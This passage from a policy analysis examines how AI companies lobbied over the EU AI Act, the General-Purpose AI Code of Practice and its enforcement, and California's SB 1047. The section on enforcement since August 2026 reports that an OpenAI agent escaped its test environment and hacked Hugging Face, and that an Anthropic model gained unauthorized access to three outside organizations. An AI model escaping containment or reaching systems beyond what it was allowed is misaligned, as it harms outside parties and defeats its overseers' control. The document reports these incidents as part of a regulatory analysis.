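The campaigners' account is partisan, but the match between Aleph Alpha's papers and the non-paper is good evidence of influence. Both companies said they were happy with the outcome. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, called the final Act "perfectly manageable". In February 2024, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft. MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* reports that the two were already negotiating while Mistral lobbied. Some of those involved in the Act suspected that Mistral had been lobbying on Microsoft's behalf. The overlap makes Mistral's appeals to European independence less convincing, but it does not prove that Microsoft directed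 the lobbying.

The governments did not get their main demand. After 36 hours of negotiation in December 2023, the EU agreed on binding rules for general-purpose models in two tiers, the structure the non-paper had opposed. All developers must meet transparency requirements, and those whose models exceed a training compute threshold must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The lobbying still had some effect. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the deal dropped most of the binding obligations Parliament had wanted, such as checks on fundamental rights, and only GPT-4 exceeded the threshold at the time.

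The non-paper's policy is a very clear case of substitution because it offered self-regulation in place of binding rules already under negotiation. The non-paper is weaker evidence about companies and their safety frameworks, because governments wrote it, the codes did not yet exist, and neither Mistral nor Aleph Alpha had a framework to cite. The two companies' arguments were mostly about competitiveness and regulating uses. OpenAI's white paper is a better example of a company citing its own safeguards, though it asked for much less.

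Mistral later missed its Seoul deadline for publishing a safety framework, which is a reason to doubt that codes without penalties would have worked.

### How the Code of Practice works

Codes took on a different role once the Act became law. The Act states model developers' duties in general terms, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on July 10, 2025, gives companies a detailed way to meet them. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the code's three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters apply to all developers of general-purpose models, while the safety and security chapter applies only to the few whose models carry systemic risk.

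Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary, but the AI Act's duties apply whether or not a company signs. Signatories can show compliance with the Act by following the Code, which gives them less paperwork and more legal certainty, while other companies must prove compliance another way. This arrangement is a mild form of deemed compliance. Independent experts drafted the Code, so companies cannot rewrite it when it becomes inconvenient. OpenAI later asked California to accept the Code as compliance with state rules as well.

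The safety chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) adopts much of the companies' own method. A signatory writes a safety framework, defines levels of risk, tests its models against them and goes ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable. The main difference is that outsiders see the results, whereas under the 2023 frameworks the companies largely checked themselves. A signatory must give its framework to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, and normally has to send it a report on each model before release. It must also report serious incidents and, in most cases, bring in independent evaluators.

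The chapter also requires signatories to consider some risks that individual companies had left out, such as harmful manipulation. Anthropic's 2023 policy had no threshold for it, although OpenAI's first framework included persuasion. The Code therefore requires the most of companies with loosely worded frameworks, such as xAI. But each company still proposes its own standard of acceptable risk, so Siméon Campos's complaint about unquantified risk still applies, although the AI Office can ask for numbers.

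Companies also lobbied over the drafts of the Code. In early 2025, Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes that paper in arguing that large technology companies succeeded in weakening the Code.

### Who signed

The European Commission lists 21 full signatories of the Code of Practice, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Mistral and Aleph Alpha, two start-ups that had fought binding rules for models, accepted a detailed code for complying with those rules. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign.

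Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. xAI said it supported AI safety, but said other parts of the Act and the Code would harm innovation and that the copyright provisions overreached. Neither company argued that its own safety framework made the Code unnecessary, so neither statement counts as substitution.

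Meta's refusal to sign the Code is still hard to reconcile with its framework, which promises to stop developing a model if the company cannot reduce a critical risk. If Meta objected mainly to the copyright rules, it could have signed the safety chapter alone, as xAI did. Because it refused, a regulator will not examine its safety promise under the Code, although the Act's own duties still apply to Meta.

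### Requests for delay

In July 2025, nearly 50 chief executives of large European companies asked for a two-year pause in parts of the Act, including the rules for general-purpose models. The Commission declined at that stage, according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*. Meta's subsidiary Facebook Germany also asked for a pause, according to its entry in the German parliament's lobbying register, *Änderungen des EU KI-Gesetzes zur Stärkung der Kohärenz mit bestehenden EU-Rechtsvorschriften* (2025). *Strengthening the EU AI Framework for Innovation and Clarity*, a paper with no named author in the same register, goes further and proposes suspending the whole Act, including the model rules, until at least August 2028 to allow a review focused on competitiveness.

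The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, saying that member states were behind on implementation and companies needed more time. CCIA, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, welcomed the proposal, Euronews (2025) reported. The resulting law, the AI Omnibus, postponed the rules for certain high-risk systems until December 2027 and for those built into regulated products until August 2028, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). It did not delay enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models, which are the ones that overlap with the companies' safety frameworks.

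### Enforcement since August 2026

Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information, examine models, order changes and impose fines. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in revenue, that is €600 million. Models on the market before the duties began in August 2025 have until 2027 to comply, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

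The office is small for the job. It had 145 staff, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, according to a Commission official cited in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026).

The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, it asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent theft of their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. The companies' frameworks cover much the same subjects, but a company that ignores a formal request can eventually face a fine. Signing the Code is becoming the normal way to comply. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler,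 a lawyer who represents model developers, writes that the office expects companies either to have signed the Code or to be meeting the terms of all three chapters by other means. If so, Meta has gained little freedom by not signing.

In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories of the Code. That summer, an OpenAI agent had escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily. According to the account of the report in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), the AI Office found these insufficient and used its legal powers to ask for more. Voluntary commitments alone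 would not give a regulator those powers.

It is less clear whether the Act covers what happened. Constantin writes that, according to lawyers, an exemption for research puts model testing outside the law. If they are right, the voluntary frameworks go further than the Act in one important respect. Anthropic's first policy applied during training, when a company may learn that it cannot contain a model.

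## OpenAI's opposition to California's SB 1047

SB 1047, a California bill by Democratic state senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco, was the nearest American counterpart to the AI Act's rules for powerful models. OpenAI announced its opposition on August 21, 2024, a week before the legislature's final votes. By then the company had published a safety framework, joined the White House and Seoul commitments, and asked Congress to license the most capable models. The bill is therefore a good test of whether OpenAI would accept a legal requirement to do what it had already promised.

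### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of over $10 million. From 2027, a state agency would have set the computing thresholds, but the dollar thresholds would have changed only with inflation. A model that cost $60 million to train from scratch would therefore not have been covered, however dangerous it was.

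The bill was meant to prevent "critical harms", including mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. They also included harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Harm did not count if the model had only supplied information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

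SB 1047 required a developer to write a safety and security protocol (SSP), the bill's name for a safety framework, before training a covered model. The SSP had to describe the developer's tests and safeguards and the conditions under which it would shut a model down, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer had complied. The developer had to follow the protocol as written, publish a redacted copy, and publish any material change within 30 days.

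The bill would also have required developers to take "reasonable care" to keep their models from posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. If such a risk remained, the developer could not release the model or use it for anything except training and testing. Reasonable care, which is similar to the standard courts apply in negligence cases, does not require a company to eliminate all risk. But a company could not have met it by writing a weak protocol and following it, because a court would also consider the quality of the protocol, how it compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the company had investigated the risks.

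Under the bill, California's attorney general could sue a developer that broke these rules. If the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty was up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $200 million of computing power, the maximum would be $20 million for the first violation and $60 million for later ones. The state could also seek damages, and it could seek court orders even if no harm had occurred.

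Other provisions created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve the agency's regulations and required companies that rent out very large computing clusters to check who their customers were. According to Daily Sabah, Wiener had softened the bill that August, partly on Anthropic's advice, and removed criminal penalties for perjury.

### How much of it OpenAI had already promised

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 was still in force when the legislature passed the bill. The table compares the two.

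| Duty in SB 1047 | OpenAI's framework at the time | Already promised or new |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety protocol and show the attorney general an unredacted copy on request | A published framework, which OpenAI could revise | Publication promised; state access new |
| Follow the protocol as written | The chief executive or a delegate made the decisions, and the board could reverse them | Promised, but with no outside enforcement |
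| Test for critical harm before release and keep records that let others repeat the tests | Tests before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute had more than doubled | Testing promised; repeatable records new |
| Do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Release only models that score "medium" or below with safeguards | Promised, by OpenAI's own measure |
| Protect the model from theft before training begins, including by sophisticated attackers | Stronger security by the time a model reached "high" risk | Partly promised; the bill's duty began earlier |
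| Be able to shut down training and every copy the developer controls | Rules for halting release or development, but no promise of a shutdown capability | Mostly new |
| Hire an independent auditor every year from 2026 and publish a redacted report | Independent audits of test results and safeguards, at intervals OpenAI chose | Partly promised |
| Report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours | Nothing comparable | New |
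| Let employees report dangers to the state without retaliation | Nothing comparable | New |
| Take reasonable care, or face penalties | Nothing comparable | New |

OpenAI had already promised most of the internal work, such as writing a plan, testing models and holding back dangerous ones. The new duties mainly let outsiders check whether it had done that work, and gave the state a remedy if it had not. Incident reporting was a smaller step than it appears in the table, because the White House commitments already included sharing information about risks, though with no deadline.

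The framework was stricter than the bill in two respects. It set a risk level above which OpenAI would not release a model, whereas the bill left courts to interpret "unreasonable" risk. OpenAI also promised to stop developing any model that remained at "critical" risk despite safeguards, while the bill's prohibition covered only use and release. But the bill covered much smaller disasters. Its threshold was $500 million in damage, whereas OpenAI had defined a catastrophe as hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, or severe harm or death for many people.

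### OpenAI's letter

In a letter to Wiener, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that the company supported the intent behind some of the bill's provisions, especially the aim of developing and releasing frontier models safely (OpenAI, 2024). His main objection was that a state would impose and enforce the bill's duties. He did not argue that audits, incident reports or any other particular duty would be unworkable.

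Kwon considered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks a matter of national security that federal agencies should handle, including the National Security Council, the Commerce Department and the defense and intelligence agencies. He warned that states would compete for scarce specialists and spread their expertise too thin. He has a point, since an attorney general's office has little experience in judging whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. But under SB 1047 developers would have run the tests themselves and had to consider guidance from the US AI Safety Institute, one of the federal bodies Kwon wanted to take the lead. California's main job would have been to check that developers had done this work and taken reasonable care.

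OpenAI also objected to "a patchwork of state laws". Conflicting state duties are a serious problem because a developer usually releases one model for the whole country, but the problem is less serious when a state requires something the developer already does. The bill also stated that it would not apply where federal law preempted it. Congress could therefore have replaced it at any time, so the main disagreement was over whether California should wait for Congress to act.

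Kwon thought Congress was making progress, and wrote that its members had presented a series of bills "to regulate frontier AI models". He named three that OpenAI supported. He said one would give the AI Safety Institute congressional backing, another would widen access to research resources, and the third would strengthen the AI workforce and AI education. All three may be worthwhile, but as he described them, none would require a developer to test a model or hold one back. If OpenAI's only concern was that the rules should be federal, it would probably have pointed to a federal bill with duties comparable to SB 1047's. If no such bill had a realistic chance of passing, that would have been a reason for California to act.

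His economic argument was that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. He quoted Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from the state, who saw a "real risk" that companies would incorporate elsewhere or "simply not release models in California". The bill's supporters said it applied to any developer doing business in the state, in which case moving would have done little to avoid it. Companies could have avoided it by withholding their models from California, but they would have lost a very large market. Sam Altman had given a similar warning about Europe in 2023 and soon dropped it.

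Kwon mentioned the White House commitments twice, both times as part of what the federal government was already doing. He wrote that OpenAI had "signed on to" President Biden's executive order on AI, which he said included the commitments. But companies do not sign executive orders, and the commitments came three months before this one. He added that the commitments had "reinforced our existing practices". He never mentioned the Preparedness Framework, which would have been the obvious evidence to cite if OpenAI wanted to argue that it could regulate itself.

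The letter is therefore at most a weak case of substitution, because Kwon argued mainly that the federal government should make the rule. His request for federal regulation is consistent with the White House commitments, which the companies had intended to last until regulation replaced them. But he also cited the commitments as evidence that federal policy was on the right track, and to that extent they supported his case against a binding state law.

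Following his advice would have had much the same practical effect as accepting a substitution argument. Until Congress acted, OpenAI's main safety duties would have remained promises that it could revise. The biggest exception was a provision of Biden's executive order. As the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) described it in a letter opposing an earlier version of the bill, the provision required developers of models posing a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health to notify the federal government when training them and to share the results of safety tests. But the next president could revoke the order without Congress's approval. OpenAI changed its position on state legislation in 2026.

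### The replies from Wiener and former OpenAI staff

Senator Scott Wiener answered the bill's opponents by calling it a light-touch measure that "codifies commitments that the largest AI companies have already voluntarily made" in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, his office's press release on the bill's 29 to 9 passage in the state senate. For OpenAI, this fairly describes the safety plan, the testing and the limits on release, but not the 72-hour reports or the whistleblower protections. It also leaves out the largest change, which was that the state could take a company to court, and a company can sincerely promise to do something without wanting to be sued over whether it did it well enough.

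Two former employees, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024), made the same point more sharply the day after Kwon's letter. In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, they told the governor and legislative leaders that they had resigned because they no longer trusted OpenAI to develop its systems safely, honestly and responsibly. They wrote that OpenAI and other developers had "already largely agreed" to the bill's requirements at the White House and in Seoul. In their view, the main difference was that SB 1047 would make companies show the public that they were keeping their commitments and hold them accountable if they were not.

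They also answered Kwon's argument for leaving the matter to the federal government. They wrote that existing federal efforts and proposals did not protect whistleblowers or stop a company from releasing a product that would foreseeably cause a catastrophe. They quoted Anthropic's worry that Congress would not act in time, and pointed out that Congress could override California's law if it did act. This answers the patchwork argument well but does less to address the concern about expertise.

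Saunders and Kokotajlo were not neutral, since they had left OpenAI in protest, but much of their argument can be checked against the texts. Their claims about events inside the company are harder to verify. They alleged that GPT-4 was released early in India in violation of OpenAI's own safety procedures, and that OpenAI required departing staff to give up the right to criticize it or risk losing millions of dollars in equity. If the first claim is true, it is a better argument for outside enforcement than any comparison of documents, because it would mean that OpenAI had broken its own rule and outsiders had no official way to find out. The second claim helps explain why they cared so much about the whistleblower provisions.

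In a brief response, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company strongly disagreed with the "mischaracterization of our position on SB 1047", according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI gets called out for opposing a proposed AI safety bill*. OpenAI's argument was still the one in Kwon's letter, that federal policy was better than a patchwork of state laws. This addresses the charge of bad faith, but not the claim that OpenAI had already agreed to most of what the bill required.

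Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI from 2022 until April 2024, also said in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) that the company had abandoned a 2022 plan to study long-term risks and obtain voluntary commitments about what companies would do when a model crossed a dangerous threshold. The results were meant to serve as "inspiration and a template for legislation and regulation". He called OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 "in some sense" a betrayal of that plan.

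This is one man's recollection, and he may have been describing what OpenAI's safety researchers hoped for more than what its executives intended. But it closely matches what METR, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei said publicly a year later, so many of the people who designed voluntary commitments probably thought they should lead to law. He also described an "increasing amount of influence by the communications and lobbying wings of OpenAI" over what its researchers could publish about risk. If he was right, a framework written by a company's researchers may be a poor guide to how its lobbyists will behave.

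### Altman's request for licensing

Critics of OpenAI's position often cited Altman's appearance before a Senate subcommittee on May 16, 2023. In his written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) called it vital that companies working on the most powerful models meet safety requirements, including testing the models internally and externally before release and publishing the results. To ensure they did, he suggested that the government consider "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a certain capability threshold. He was firmer in person, telling a senator that he would first create a federal licensing agency, according to Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*.

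SB 1047 was milder than a licensing system, in which a developer has to wait for the government's permission and can lose its right to operate. Under the bill, a developer would have decided for itself whether to release a model, then defended that decision if the attorney general sued. The bill's requirements for testing, outside audits and published reports were close to those Altman had called vital.

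OpenAI could fairly reply that Altman, like Kwon, had asked for a federal system. He also wanted the threshold to depend on what models could do, while SB 1047 used computing power and cost. These differences rebut the simplest version of the charge, that he called for regulation and then opposed it. They do not explain why the company later asked for less. In 2023 Altman suggested a federal licensing agency. Fifteen months later, Kwon's examples of good federal policy were bills on research resources and education, and a bill to support an institute that wrote voluntary guidance.

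### Other companies and trade groups

In mid-August, The Nation (2024) reported that none of the major AI companies supported the bill. Google told legislators that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment", according to Local News Matters. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reports that Google, Meta and Microsoft all sent long letters that said little about the whistleblower provisions. When asked, OpenAI pointed to its own whistleblower policy. This hints that OpenAI was offering its policy as a substitute for that part of the bill, but a company policy cannot do the same job as the bill, which would have protected employees who went to the state because they did not trust the company.

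Meta's objections were more technical. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* quotes a five-page letter in which Rob Sherman, a Meta policy executive, wrote that the bill created "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist". He added that there were no established benchmarks for the safety tests the bill called for, and that industry and governments were still working out which ones to use.

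That was largely true, but Meta had joined the White House and Seoul commitments, which also relied on testing. A company that can promise to test its models before the science is settled can presumably also test them under a law. A law changes who bears the cost if the tests prove inadequate, though under the final bill a developer that had taken reasonable care would have had a defense.

Sherman also argued that the bill put unrealistic obligations on open-source developers, which publish their models for others to download and change. Wiener replied that it did not ban open-source releases or cover start-ups. The final text addressed the most obvious problem by requiring developers to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled. But their duty of care still extended to some copies that other people had modified. Meta, which released its models openly, would therefore have taken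 on more legal risk than OpenAI, which mostly kept its models on its own servers, so Meta had a stronger commercial reason to oppose the bill.

Elon Musk of xAI was the exception among the leading developers' chief executives. On August 26 he wrote that it was "a tough call", but that California should probably pass the bill, and that he had supported AI regulation for more than 20 years. xAI had not published a safety framework and would not publish a draft until the following February, so Musk was supporting a law that would have required more of his company than it had promised. He also had less to lose from his statement than a company that sent a formal letter offering specific commitments, and it is hard to know how much xAI would have done to support the bill.

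Investors and start-ups joined the opposition. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener that the bill would hinder innovation and weaken American leadership in AI. More than 130 start-up founders and the start-up investor Y Combinator warned that the bill's vague language could "kill California tech", although its cost thresholds would have excluded nearly all start-ups unless they spent heavily building on a covered model. NetChoice (2024) and other signatories of a joint letter wanted the state to regulate the misuse of models rather than their development.

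The trade associations came closest to a true substitution argument. In March, a coalition that included TechNet, CCIA and the Software and Information Industry Association (SIIA) complained that the bill was "more far-reaching than anything seen to date in voluntary commitments". This was a reasonable criticism of that version, which required a developer to establish that a model was safe before training it. As the coalition pointed out, a company cannot test a model that does not yet exist. The final text no longer contained that requirement, so by August the complaint was much weaker.

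Shortly before the vote, the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) urged Assembly members to vote no, arguing that the country needed a national approach. It said many of the Chamber's members had joined the White House commitments for this reason, and it cited draft guidance from the AI Safety Institute as proof that the federal government was acting. Neither the commitments nor the guidance was binding, so the Chamber was in effect offering voluntary measures as a national substitute for a state law, though it presented this as an argument about federalism.

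SIIA and the Consumer Technology Association (CTA) made a similar case in their veto request (SIIA and CTA, 2024). They wrote that leading companies were working closely with the AI Safety Institute, and called this "a sensible way to advance frontier model safety" while methods of measuring risk were still at an early stage. Their argument was stronger than the Chamber's, because cooperation with the institute could produce the standards that Meta said were missing. But a legal duty doesn't rule out such cooperation, and the bill would have required developers to consider the institute's guidance.

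Other groups' arguments relied less on voluntary action. CCIA (2024) mentioned its support for the White House's voluntary measures but opposed the bill on the grounds that developers would be responsible for uses they could not foresee. The *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) called the bill premature and said it would duplicate federal efforts. None of these letters shows what individual members, such as Google, thought of the argument.

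### Governor Newsom's veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected mainly that the bill used cost and computing power to decide which models to regulate. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also criticized it for ignoring whether a system made critical decisions, handled sensitive data or operated in high-risk settings, and for applying strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model.

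The first criticism is valid, because the state agency could have changed the computing thresholds but not the $100 million minimum, so it could not have extended the law to a cheap model that turned out to be dangerous. But this is a reason to cover more models, and the veto left California with no such law for any of them. Newsom's point about basic functions is less convincing, because a general-purpose model that helps one customer write emails might help another design a weapon. The developers made the same assumption in their own frameworks. OpenAI tested the most dangerous things a model could do, regardless of what customers intended to use it for.

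Newsom rejected much of OpenAI's case. He disagreed with those who said California had no role in regulating the technology's national security implications, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe. He also wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted", and that bad actors should face clear and enforceable consequences. He wanted a law based on better evidence about how AI systems and their abilities were developing. The same day, he announced that his administration had enlisted experts to help the state, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

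Newsom did not mention the White House commitments, the Seoul pledge or any company's safety framework. The closest he came was citing the AI Safety Institute's work on national security guidance, alongside risk analyses by California agencies, as examples of policy grounded in science. SIIA and CTA had recommended the institute's work as a better route to safety, but Newsom did not say that it made legislation unnecessary. His main objection was much closer to the California Chamber of Commerce's argument, made in both March and August, that the bill was both too broad and too narrow because it equated a model's size with its risk.

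On the public evidence, voluntary commitments did not persuade Governor Newsom to veto SB 1047. His veto message may not give all his reasons, however. He had heard from companies, trade groups and members of Congress from his own party, including Nancy Pelosi. The message began by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and the fear of losing AI companies may have mattered more to him than the message suggests.

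## Anthropic's conditional support for SB 1047

Anthropic had published the first safety framework, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called such frameworks a prototype for regulation. The company responded to SB 1047 with two letters. In the first, dated July 23, 2024, it listed the changes legislators would have to make to win its support. In the second, sent on August 21, the day OpenAI announced its opposition, Amodei gave Governor Newsom a guarded but favorable assessment of the amended bill.

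The July bill was stricter than the one the legislature passed. Foley & Lardner's *California Dreamin* (2024), a law firm's summary from that month, describes a safety and security protocol that had to provide "reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers also had to send copies of the protocol to the Frontier Model Division, a proposed state office. A California Assembly committee analysis called the bill "a strong framework for effective oversight".

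### The July letter

Anthropic began by conceding the main argument for a law, that private companies lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks and that regulation should supply them. It supported what it called the bill's "safety core", meaning that frontier developers should have a safety plan, tell the public honestly how it works, and have a reason to make it effective. These positions suggest that Anthropic did not think voluntary action made the law unnecessary.

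Anthropic's main objection was to pre-harm enforcement, meaning legal action over inadequate safety measures before any harm has occurred. Under the July version of the bill, the state could have sought large penalties from a developer whose safety plan fell short of the required standard, even if nothing had gone wrong. Anthropic saw a substantial risk that the state would misjudge which measures prevent catastrophes. It proposed that the law require each developer to publish a plan but let the developer decide its contents. Before any harm, the state could act only if a company failed to publish or implement its plan, made materially false statements about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe.

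The word "implement" made this proposal stronger than it might seem. If a developer's plan promised to pause training when a test gave a warning, as Anthropic's did, and the developer kept training anyway, the state could have sued at once. It could not have sued on that ground if the developer had never promised to pause.

Anthropic also wanted legislators to drop the Frontier Model Division. It complained that the state bodies involved had no firsthand experience of developing frontier models. Almost any new regulator lacks firsthand experience of the work it regulates, and an agency can hire people who have it. Anthropic's stronger objection was that the Division's mandate was broad and vague, so developers could not predict what it would require of them.

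Anthropic asked that developers have 15 days instead of 72 hours to report a safety incident, because it thought a short deadline would distract the people dealing with the problem. That worry is reasonable for a full report, but the incidents in the final bill included the theft of a model's weights, and two weeks is a long time for the state not to know that criminals have a dangerous model. A brief early notice, with details to follow, would have addressed most of the concern. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #78*, an issue of his AI newsletter, that legislators kept the 72 hours because it matched the existing requirement for cybersecurity incidents.

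### The Responsible Scaling Policy as evidence for both sides

Anthropic used its own framework to argue for a mandatory plan but against mandatory standards. By July 2024, it had applied its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) to two major product launches. It told legislators that the policy was an effective way to manage risk and a reasonable burden for any company that could afford to spend $100 million training a model. This is a good argument for codification, since Anthropic's use of the policy is strong evidence that such companies could comply with a similar requirement.

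In the same letter, Anthropic cited the policy as evidence that the field was too young for detailed rules. Amodei and other leaders had spent months drafting it but still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. The policy was less than a year old, and no company had an older one. If Anthropic was still working out what its own policy meant, a state agency was unlikely to know enough to set standards for everyone. Anthropic compared such policies to "wet clay" and warned that strict rules could lock the industry into poor practices.

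The two arguments are partly compatible. A hospital can show that it can afford an infection-control plan without knowing which plan works best, and a law can require a plan without specifying its contents. The claim that the policy was effective is harder to defend, because Anthropic acknowledged that existing models were mostly not yet capable of catastrophic harm. Two launches could therefore show that its procedure was workable, but not that it prevented disasters.

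Legislators can set a minimum standard even when the best one is uncertain. Anthropic could have proposed, for example, that every plan include tests of whether a model could help with biological weapons and state when the company would stop. Its own policy already did both. At Bletchley Park, Amodei had hoped that governments would build testing and auditing regimes with real oversight. The July proposal would have held companies accountable for dishonesty and disasters, but no public body would have judged whether their tests were adequate. Although Anthropic did not ask legislators to remove the bill's outside audits, an auditor has less to check when the developer chooses its own requirements.

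### How liability would have worked

Anthropic proposed replacing state standards with what it called a deterrence model. If a flaw in a developer's plan materially contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability even if someone else had carried out the attack. A catastrophe still meant mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage.

Anthropic argued that AI developers have a duty to investigate catastrophic uses of their models and take reasonable measures against them, because they can train a model to refuse to help. It contrasted them with laptop manufacturers, who have no realistic way to stop a terrorist from using a laptop to plan an attack. Courts do not blame the manufacturers in such cases.

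Suppose criminals remove a model's refusals with a little extra training, then use the model to shut down a power grid, causing $600 million in damage. The developer's plan called for testing the model with its refusals removed in this way, and the developer had followed the plan throughout. Outside experts had also tried and failed to get the model to help with such an attack. A court would probably find that the developer had taken reasonable care.

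If the developer had tested the model only with its refusals intact, although its competitors routinely tested for tampering, its plan would have been defective. The defect would have helped the attackers, so the developer would probably have had to pay part of the $600 million. If the plan had been weak only on biological weapons, that weakness would not have contributed to a cyberattack and should not have counted under Anthropic's proposal.

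Legislators adopted Anthropic's central idea, but the bill's final text made the quality of a plan "relevant but not conclusive" in judging reasonable care, so a company could have lost in court despite a good plan or won despite a mediocre one. Courts would also have compared competitors' plans. A weak plan would have looked normal if every company's was weak, but each company that improved its plan would have made the others look worse. This would have suited Anthropic, which had been working on its framework for longer than anyone else.

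Liability deters least when the possible disaster is largest, because a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a $60 million safeguard cuts the chance of a $100 billion catastrophe by one percentage point. The safeguard is worth $1 billion to society on average. But a company with $5 billion in assets can lose only those assets, so the safeguard is worth only $50 million to its owners, and if they care only about money they will not pay for it. A rule that the state can enforce before any harm occurs avoids this problem. In August, Amodei mentioned regulating insurance as another way to create incentives. That could help if companies had to insure themselves for more than they were worth.

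### What the legislature changed

The bill passed the Assembly's appropriations committee on August 15 with substantial amendments. The table compares Anthropic's main requests with the final text.

| Anthropic's request | Final text | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Before harm, enforce only against missing or ignored plans, false statements and imminent risks | Main penalties only for harm or an imminent threat; court orders possible for any violation | Partly adopted |
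| Make the plan's quality a factor in judging reasonable care | One of several factors | Adopted |
| Drop the Frontier Model Division | Division gone, but an existing agency took over guidance, computing thresholds and audit rules | Partly adopted |
| Publish a redacted plan instead of filing it with the Division | Redacted plan public; attorney general can see the full version | Adopted |
| Remove uniform pricing rules for computing power and AI models | Removed | Adopted |
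| Remove references to perjury and criminal penalties | Removed | Adopted |
| Do not require precise, reproducible test details before training | Details due before release, but others must be able to repeat the tests | Partly adopted |
| Treat a fine-tuned model as new only above $10 million or 10% of the original's cost, whichever is greater | $10 million minimum, with no 10% test | Partly adopted |
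| Replace deletion of a model's weights as a remedy with secure storage | Deletion no longer named; secure storage not added | Partly adopted |
| Leave contractors out of the whistleblower rules | Contractors still covered, but they can use the developer's reporting process | Partly adopted |
| Protect whistleblowers only over false statements or breaches of the plan | Also protects reports of any unreasonable risk of critical harm | Refused |
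| Report incidents within 15 days | 72 hours | Refused |
| Remove identity checks on customers renting very large computing clusters | Kept | Refused |
| Exclude US military and intelligence operations from "critical harm" and delete its catch-all category | No such exclusion in the definition; catch-all kept | Refused |

Mowshowitz was more generous when he reviewed the amendments before Amodei's second letter. Of 15 requests, he counted eight as fully or nearly met, five as partly met and two as refused. For example, he treated the end of the Division as a complete success for Anthropic, although most of the Division's important powers had only moved elsewhere. He also credited the company with a national security exception that does not appear in the final definition of critical harm.

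Some of the August changes made the bill stricter. Nathan Calvin was a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. His *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* explains that the state's guidance for auditors became binding rules, and that developers now had to publish plans they would previously have sent only to the Division. Audits were to start in 2028 in the version described in the California Assembly committee's analysis, but the final bill moved them up to 2026.

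Legislators seem to have weakened enforcement in one respect more than Anthropic had asked. Anthropic wanted the state to be able to act early against a company that published no plan or lied about one. Under the California Legislature's final text, a developer that never wrote a plan could have faced a court order, but it could have faced the large penalties tied to training costs only if the failure caused harm or an imminent threat.

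### The August letter

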